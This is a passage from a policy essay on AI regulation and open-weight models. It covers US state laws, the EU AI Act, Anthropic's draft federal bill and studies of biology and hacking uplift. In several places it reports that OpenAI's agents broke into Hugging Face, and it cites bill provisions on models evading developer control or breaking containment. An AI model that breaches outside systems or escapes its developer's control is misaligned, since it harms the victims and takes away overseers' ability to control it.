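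| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | All such models; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for systemic risk also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No, but the developer must notify the European Commission of a systemic-risk model | Partial exemption, lost if the model has systemic risk | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the accompanying code of practice; xAI signed its safety chapter; Meta refused |

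Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. The Decoder's June 2026 news report *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic backed.

A threshold in FLOPs translates roughly into money. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, and suppose it rents for $2 an hour. Then a training run at California's line takes

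10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and costs about $140 million. A run at the EU's line costs about $14 million. So a startup that has raised $30 million could cross the European line, but it couldn't get near the Californian one.

A startup that raises enough money to cross California's computing-power threshold is still exempt from most of SB 53 until its revenue passes $500 million. Until then, it only has to publish some basic information about each model, report serious incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. A company that adapts somebody else's large model has no obligations, because only the computing power it uses itself counts towards the threshold. The fixed cost of compliance could ruin a small firm, but it falls almost entirely on companies that can easily afford it. These state laws therefore give very little support to the claim that AI regulation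 protects incumbents.

Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also count against that claim. One of his objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. That limit is what spared startups from the bill's requirements.

The legislation also became milder over time. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster. SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, has no such rule. New York's RAISE Act had one when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed it and brought the text close to SB 53. Both laws now mostly require disclosure. New York also requires registration, but this amounts to a licence only if an official can refuse an applicant.

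A law can be easy to obey because it achieves little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could be catastrophic, points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. If he's right, laws like SB 53 put little burden on small developers but also do little to restrain large ones.

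### What a publisher of weights can't do

Suppose a company learns that someone is using its model to break into hospitals' computers. If the model is closed, the company can read the logs, shut the account and improve the filter the same day. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights and run them on their own machines, the company has no logs or accounts to act on. It can publish a safer version, but the attacker won't install it. He may also be using a modified copy, since a third party could have trained the model not to refuse.

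A law might require developers to monitor how people use a model, withdraw it, and take responsibility for what others turn it into. These demands are routine for a closed service but impossible, or nearly so, for a publisher of weights. SB 1047 touched on the last two, which is why open-source developers fought it so hard.

The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics read early drafts as covering every copy in the world, which would have prevented anyone from publishing the weights of a covered model. Wiener amended the bill, and the version the legislature passed only required developers to be able to shut down copies under their own control. A publisher of weights could do that by switching off its own servers.

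The duty concerning modified copies was harder to fix. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor a derivative of it would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Derivatives included copies that someone else had fine-tuned, unless that person had spent at least $10 million and used a great deal of computing power, in which case they became the responsible developer. If a startup spent $9 million retraining an open-weight model and the result helped somebody attack the power grid, the original publisher might have had to show that it had taken reasonable care.

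Supporters could say that "reasonable care" means what a sensible developer would do in the circumstances. Before publishing a model, a company could pay people to strip its safeguards and then test what it could do. The company could publish the model if the stripped version couldn't do serious harm. Otherwise, the difficulty of recalling it would be a strong reason not to publish.

Opponents could answer that no court had decided what reasonable care means for open weights, and that a company's lawyers would advise it not to become the test case. The penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million run. The operator of a closed service could cite its monitoring and bans as evidence of care, while a publisher of open weights could cite only the tests it ran before release. This argument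 seems right, and it means the bill would have treated the two kinds of developer differently even though it used the same words for both.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's view that open-weight frontier models could not have complied with SB 1047 seems too strong for the bill's final text. The bill also would not have applied to any open-weight model then available. The largest prominent one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, less than half of the bill's threshold. The bill did, however, pose a real threat to the next generation of open models.

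SB 53 almost completely avoids the problem that developers can't withdraw open models once they are released. It requires developers to describe what they do and to report certain incidents, so a company that can't withdraw its model can truthfully say so. Some of these incidents hardly arise for open models. For example, there is little reason to steal weights that anyone can get for free.

### The European exemption and where it ends

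The EU's AI Act is the only one of these measures with a special rule for open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence, along with information on its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model. The developer must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

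The Commission's guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences allow only research or require very popular services to ask for separate permission. The Manhattan Institute reports that among open releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones use Apache 2.0 or MIT, two very permissive licences. Other licences can also qualify, but on these figures the exemption looks more useful to Chinese developers than to American ones.

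A model that counts as a systemic risk loses the exemption, and its developer takes on the extra duties. Llama 3.1 405B, which SB 1047 would not have covered, was trained with nearly four times the compute of the European threshold. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests. If that fails, the developer must test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open model is no harder to test than a closed one, but its risks are harder to reduce because the usual methods (filters, user bans and quick fixes) stop working once the weights are released.

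The Act also allows the Commission to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a closed model could comply quickly. An order against an open-weight model could stop the developer from offering further downloads, and websites that host models might cooperate, but existing copies would remain in use.

Businesses that modify an open model face fewer obligations under the European Commission's guidelines than they would under a strict reading of the EU AI Act. A business becomes the legal provider of a modified model only if its changes use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly any startup fine-tuning a large model comes close to that threshold.

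The European threshold seems more likely than the American ones to burden small developers. It is ten times lower, it has no revenue test, and the $14 million cost of training a model that reaches it falls every year as chips improve. But it isn't a licensing requirement, because a developer who notifies the Commission doesn't have to wait for an answer.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Congress had passed no federal law on AI safety when Politico reported, on 16 October 2026, that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft of one. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or badly injuring over 50 people or causing losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack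 or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to convince a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

The bill would also make developers test their models, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each company periodically. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would preempt, or override, state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

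This is much less restrictive than licensing. A model can be released if nobody objects, and the government must meet a high standard for its objection to succeed. July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have met that standard, since it killed nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage.

David Sacks still objected to the draft bill because of its threshold, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. In a post of 17 October, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Six weeks later, he said the threshold was about a hundredth of what the leading models used, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs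 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks is right that the 10²⁵ threshold is low. At $14 million a run, plenty of startups could reach it. But according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework on which Anthropic based the bill covers developers of very large models only if they also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If the bill keeps this financial test, a startup with $20 million in revenue could train at ten times the threshold and have no obligations under it. If the bill drops the test, Sacks has found a serious defect, which Anthropic could fix by adding one sentence.

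The framework's spending test is a sensible addition to California's approach because it would cover a laboratory that has billions from investors but no product to sell. Such a laboratory has no revenue, so most of SB 53 doesn't apply to it, but it can build a model as dangerous as anyone else's.

Federal preemption of state AI laws helps large companies more than small ones. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act already don't apply to small developers, so replacing several such laws with one would not reduce the burden on most startups. Technology groups argue that differing state laws are a burden, and they surely are for a company that has to comply in three states at once.

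### The attack from the safety side

People who worry about AI catastrophes disliked the draft more than Sacks did, for the opposite reason. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was offering to give up important state laws in return for some transparency and not much enforcement. He also collected the reactions of people who had studied the text:

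- Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in the summer. Their bill gives an agency much more power to write detailed rules and to shut models down in an emergency.
- Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. Officials would have to prove that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Meanwhile, states would lose their own power to suspend a model.
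- Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, noted that Anthropic had written in June that Congress shouldn't override state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as its own framework. He considered the bill weaker than the framework, so by that standard it should not have overridden anything.

Bullock also objected that the government would not license the evaluators. If anyone can register, he argued, evaluators will compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Licensing evaluators could, however, have a similar effect to licensing models. If only three firms had a licence and the law required an audit before each release, a small developer might wait months for an appointment while the evaluators served their biggest clients.

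Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework for discussion with a few congressional offices. He said preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and promised to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz, whose objections appear with Cimino's defence on thezvi, thought this better than nothing but still unacceptable, because the federal standard on offer wasn't strong.

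Cimino wanted courts to act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces or chemicals, while guarding against abuse of the power. Mowshowitz answered that he would take the model down first and argue about it afterwards, because factories pose ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the company.

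Cimino's concern about abuse is plausible. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock also thought that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit these powers if they didn't trust the executive branch, because a president could use them against a company he disliked. Small and open developers have the same reason to want a judge involved, and less money for a long court case.

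They also disagreed about incidents. Mowshowitz complained that the bill's thresholds were so high that an episode like the one at Hugging Face wouldn't trigger anything. But Cimino had said that the draft requires companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If so, the company would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, though the government couldn't have used it to block the model.

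By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Any revision seems unlikely to satisfy both groups of critics, because a lower threshold for blocking would please Calvin and alarm Sacks. Broad power to write rules, as in the FRONTIER Act, would let an agency respond to new dangers, but it could also let the agency extend its rules to smaller companies without another vote in Congress.

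### Amodei's five principles

Amodei went considerably further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes an outline of a federal law to slow development down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describe its five principles:

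1. A company would assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, and it would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
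4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency could block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability if safeguards had not kept up.

The first and third principles are disclosure and auditing. The second could be blocking or licensing, depending on a detail that a bill would have to settle. It is a blocking power with compulsory tests if a company may release its model after the tests unless the government objects, and a licence if the company has to wait for a pass. In June Amodei had compared models to aircraft, whose makers have to wait for a certificate, and had written that the release of models "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

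Amodei's fifth principle comes closest to the licence that Altman asked for in 2023. An agency would decide which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require, and a company without those safeguards could not lawfully train the model. Amodei could let the company judge first whether its safeguards are good enough and let the agency overrule it. That would stop short of a licence, but a careful company would probably ask the agency before spending a billion dollars on training.

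The essay lowers the threshold from an imminent catastrophe, as in the October draft, to an unacceptable risk. Its position on the states also differs from the draft's. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, Amodei writes that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies that follow the rules would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

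The essay is vaguer about who would be exempt. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as saying the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". The word "disproportionately" leaves room for some duties on everyone else. The commentary also reproduces a reply that contrasts this promise with the draft bill's 10²⁵ threshold and notes that California and New York both set thresholds ten times higher. The promise would be much easier to believe if the draft bill adopted their threshold along with the revenue and spending tests.

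Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video startup called Argil, fears that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams will let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would have that power. That isn't quite true, since Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. But such a process won't protect newcomers unless the statute includes specifics such as deadlines and published tests.

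The waiting period is poorly suited to protecting a market leader. It would delay only the use of a model to develop its successor, not sales. Because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, the leading company would have to wait first, and a rival building a model no better than the leader's might not have to wait at all. That could give the rival time to overtake the leader.

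This rule is hard to apply to open weights. If a company published a new frontier model on the first day of its waiting period, it could not use the model in its own research, but any competitor could download it and start using it to improve their own. To prevent this, the law would have to bind everyone who downloads the weights or forbid publishing them until the wait is over. Only the ban on early publication is practical, and foreign developers could ignore either requirement.

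Regulators can also reverse the release of a closed model by having it withdrawn, but they can't do this with an open-weight model. A law that relies on blocking releases will therefore tend to turn into licensing for open weights, because an agency that can't correct its mistakes afterwards will want to decide beforehand. Legislators could limit this by requiring advance review only for open models above a high capability threshold, with a deadline after which the developer can publish.

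### What Congress had done by December

None of this was law by the beginning of December 2026. Besides the FRONTIER Act, there was also a draft bill on catastrophic risks from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Their ban would apply equally to a tiny laboratory and to Google, and neither could apply for a licence to build such AI.

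The November midterms changed the prospects for all of these bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, but that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. A political scientist quoted by Stanton expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber (290 and 67 if everyone votes), so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. That would make the fight over preemption more important, since the strictest rules may be state laws that a federal law could overrule.

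### A "FINRA for AI"

Another proposal would have a body outside the government do the testing. Its critics call it a "FINRA for AI", after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency. Sacks says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are behind the idea. In August 2026 remarks included in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls the "self-regulatory" label a fig leaf for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release.

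This is an opponent's description, so supporters may have something else in mind. If it's accurate, the proposal is licensing, no matter who runs the office. A body that tested models and published the results but couldn't delay any model would be closer to an auditor.

FINRA is unlikely to reassure people who dislike licences, since most brokerage firms must join it to deal with the public. But it reserves some board seats for small firms, which is one way to limit the power of the biggest ones. An AI body could do the same for small developers and publishers of open weights. Otherwise, the companies with the most staff to spare would probably write the tests.

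### The antitrust exemption

AI companies are asking Congress for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the Manhattan Institute, the companies want to cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. In September, the National Security Agency and others warned of "industrial-scale" copying by Chinese companies.

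Some cooperation of this kind is harmless. If OpenAI finds a thousand fake accounts copying its model, telling Google about them harms only the copiers. In 2015 Congress gave companies a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks, and it could write a similar one for attacks on AI models.

The "safety cartel" that Max von Thun warned of begins when companies agree on how to treat customers and rivals. If the four largest developers agreed to hold back new models for three months so that everyone could finish testing, that might well be safer. But it would also let each of them keep selling its old model without worrying that a competitor would release a better one, much as oil producers gain from agreeing to pump less. If they shared a list of customers suspected of distillation, a startup that one company had listed by mistake, or because the startup was becoming a nuisance,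 could lose access to every leading model at once.

An exemption could cover the exchange of evidence about attacks and leave each company to decide for itself whom to ban. If governments want a slower pace, they can publicly require it by law, as Amodei's essay proposes, so that companies don't have to agree on it among themselves.

The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the exemption only to companies that release open-weight models on a schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. It admits that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and that few models meet all three conditions. Unlike a licence requirement, the arrangement would be voluntary, because a company that didn't want the exemption would have no obligations under it.

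The bargain would help small companies that build on other people's models. Once weights are public, many firms can host the same model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. That would limit what a cartel could charge, at least to customers who can manage with a slightly older model. But startups whose business is training open models would have to compete with free models that the richest companies in the industry release on a government-approved schedule.

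The evaluations also give a company that wants to keep its weights secret a reason to want its model to fail, provided it can keep the exemption anyway. Congress could address this by suspending the exemption until a model passes, but the company would then have a reason to want a lenient evaluator.

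## Whether open-weight models add to the danger

The Manhattan Institute's plan to evaluate open-weight models before their release makes sense only if some models are too dangerous to publish. The companies that warn about this danger mostly sell closed models, which compete with open ones. That is a good reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### What a developer gives up

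The safety case against releasing weights is that the developer can't recall them, monitor their use or keep their safeguards in place. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that some control remains, because many people run large models through a hosting company, which knows which models it is running and could watch for misuse. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA make a similarly qualified claim in a joint paper, that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". But the criminals the safeguards are meant to stop don't need a host if they have their own machines.

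These properties aren't dangerous by themselves. A model that can only write limericks is harmless even if nobody can recall it. Open weights add risk only if the model can do something worth guarding against and a closed version would have had safeguards that worked. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", but neither condition is true by definition.

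### Compared with what

Kapoor and colleagues propose asking about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search or other models, already make possible. They apply their six-step test to the software example below, and the same steps can be applied to a novice who wants to make a virus. The paper's 25 authors include staff of Meta and Hugging Face, so some of the proposal's supporters have commercial interests too.

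| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making a virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would do what, and with what resources? | A hacker, a small group or a state uses a model to search software for weaknesses | Someone without laboratory training tries to produce a dangerous virus |
| 2. How large is the risk without open models? | Already large, since attackers have long had free automated tools | Small but not zero, since much of the information is public |
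| 3. What defences exist? | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Checks on orders for DNA, limits on access to laboratories, disease surveillance |
| 4. What do open models add? | Little in 2024, when the authors knew of no successful use by attackers | Disputed |
| 5. How easily can defenders respond? | Fairly easily, because they can search their own software first | With difficulty, because a vaccine takes months at best |
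| 6. What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Lack of knowledge is what stops people, rather than lack of materials or skill |

The test doesn't always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues found that they already posed considerable marginal risk in one area, fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but they can now adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and they have harmed real victims this way. For most other dangers, the research was incomplete. Of seven earlier studies of misuse, six skipped or only partly completed at least one step of the test. Those studies may still be right, but they can't by themselves show that open models raise the risk.

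How much danger open-weight models add depends largely on the comparison in step 4. Suppose that out of 1,000 would-be attackers, 10 would succeed with the internet alone, 14 with an open-weight model, and 13 with a closed model whose safeguards often fail. The open-weight model adds four successful attackers compared with the internet alone, but only one compared with the closed model. If better safeguards stopped the closed model from helping attackers at all, publishing the weights would add four. Improving the safeguards on closed models therefore strengthens the case against open-weight models, even if the open-weight models haven't changed.

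How much danger a release adds also depends on other developers' plans. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in three months, a developer that publishes today gives attackers three extra months. A rule that bound every developer could prevent much more harm than one company's restraint, but no single country can impose one.

OpenAI ran a version of this test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and described it in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level for biology. This shows that gpt-oss wasn't unusually capable, but not that attackers could already get equal help elsewhere, because o3 had safeguards.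 The comparison with other open-weight models is therefore more useful.

### The missing control group

A 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to publish, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn looked up the sources it cited for this and, in the essay *Propaganda or Science*, set two conditions for taking such a claim seriously. A model must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and lack of information must be a significant part of what stops them from making the weapons. For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so it makes more sense to control uranium than to censor physics textbooks.

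The experiment that these papers cited most often didn't test whether chatbots help more than a search engine does. Students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots named possible pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. No second group of students tried the same task with a search engine. In a later experiment, people with some knowledge of biology questioned Meta's open-weight Llama 2, including a version without its safeguards, about an extinct strain of influenza. The participants found some of the necessary information, but this experiment also had no internet-only group.

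1a3orn is right that these experiments can't support a claim about marginal risk. If 30% of people find a fact with a chatbot, we need to know whether 5% or 60% would have found it with Google.

But as several commenters replied, the policy paper didn't say that existing models were too risky, and in a footnote it explicitly denied making that claim. The Llama 2 researchers also wrote that they were especially concerned about future models. That position is coherent, but an experiment on Llama 2 does little to support it.

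1a3orn also noticed that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for a lot of AI safety work, had funded most of the groups involved. The essay suggests that the foundation may have wanted citations for a conclusion it had already reached, but funding patterns can't establish that motive. The stronger criticism is that a study without a control group can never show that open models add no danger.

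Studies with control groups followed within months. In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, reported on teams that played attackers planning biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Access to the model made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. Kapoor and colleagues cite this study and a similar one by OpenAI, and add that access to information might not be a major barrier to such attacks anyway. Both studies used models from 2023 and tested planning, without requiring participants to grow a pathogen.

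### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with minimal laboratory experience as they worked in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for an open-weight model of the same ability. Nobody taught the participants any techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

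The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to establish that the models didn't help. If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without, the group with models would have had the higher success rate. The success rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So if 6.6 out of every 100 people succeed with the internet alone, the data are compatible with about 1.6 to 17 succeeding with a model.

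The researchers had expected many more successes, around 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the models probably didn't have a large effect, but that measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample.

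The more detailed results lean slightly the other way. With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, and they got there about six days sooner. More of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Modest help is still the best guess. (Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.)

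The trial is also some evidence against 1a3orn's suspicion about funding. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, yet the main result made it harder for any of those companies to argue that its models were dangerous.

### Why newer models could do better

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In their reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) explain one reason. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they went through the participants' chats and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to work out which pieces fitted together before touching any equipment.

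Of the 56 people in the model group who requested the right pieces, many asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with the right method. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original count compared those 12 with all 56, which gave a rate of 21% and suggested that most had failed at the bench. The chatbots often gave bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

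Better models could therefore remove part of the obstacle. But more than half of the 29 people who chose the right pieces still failed. With good advice, the others might not have matched even that group's 41% success rate, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work.

Language models help novices much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and found that those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that included an expert comparison. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter, puts the scores at 5% without models and 17% with them, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The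 laboratory trial used models of the same generation, and the contrast suggests that how well people answer questions with a model is a poor guide to whether they can make anything with its help.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If safeguards on the closed models of 2025 stopped so little, an open-weight model of the same ability would have added little to the danger. Companies have since added stricter classifiers, so this may no longer hold.

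The newest models still make mistakes in planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design a complete procedure for assembling DNA. GPT-6 Astra, the best of those tested, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol, and when allowed up to ten attempts, it solved 36 of 50. An experienced biologist would routinely catch the errors that spoiled the plans, but a novice with ten plans couldn't tell which one works, so for now these models probably help trained people more than beginners. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on which group benefits more, since the typical American mass shooter has no particular expertise. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each would start much closer to success.

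Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The 2025 trial is still informative about open-weight models because they lag behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at four to eight months. If the lag is similar in biology, people could download models about as capable as the trial's by early 2026. The trial's weak evidence of danger therefore applies roughly to the open-weight models of that time, and much less to later ones.

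### Four to seven months

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested the hacking abilities of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind the most advanced closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these simulations as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no defenders,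 so the results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-guarded company.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper, and their safeguards barely interfered with the tests. A long attack run cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

While open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, defenders with access to the closed ones can find and fix flaws before everyone else has an equally good tool. Suppose a software company needs one month to find a flaw with a new closed model and two months to write and test the repair. If open-weight models are ten months behind, the company's customers have seven months to install the repair. If they are four months behind, customers have one month. Most phones would get the repair in time, but scanners that a hospital updates once a year would not.

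The gap may not stay this size. Two closed models tested in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would have put a matching open-weight model between August and November, but AISI cautions that its results don't predict how quickly open models will repeat those jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its American counterpart but was well behind the leading US models. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks.

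So the marginal risk in hacking is no longer obviously low, as it was when Kapoor and colleagues assessed it. Their assessment assumed that defenders would have better tools, but the lag gives them that advantage for only a few months. This supports delaying some open releases more than banning them, because a particular set of flaws becomes less dangerous once people repair them.

### Openness as a defence

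Howard would rather give everyone the powerful model because he thinks far more people want to protect society than to attack it. Restricting open weights weakens these defenders too. According to Philip Rathle, a technology executive quoted by Cybernews, Hugging Face defended itself with open models when OpenAI's agents broke in, because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. His account is second-hand, but the problem he describes is likely. A request to analyse an attack looks a lot like a request to carry one out, so a closed model's filters may block the victim's request, and a company doesn't have time to apply for vetted access during a break-in.

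Open weights also let outsiders check a model instead of relying on its owner's word. Ben Brooks, former head of public policy at Stability AI, has defended open models partly on these grounds. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, is impossible without the weights, and other studies need models without filters. Researchers also need to be able to repeat experiments years later, which they can't do if the owner of a closed model has retired it.

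Another argument for open weights is that nobody can switch off a downloaded model. When the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June 2026, customers who depended on them had to find something else, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running. This permanence worries AISI, but it also protects people against a bad decision by a government or a company. Which matters more depends on whether we are more worried about criminals or about the governments and companies that can shut a model off.

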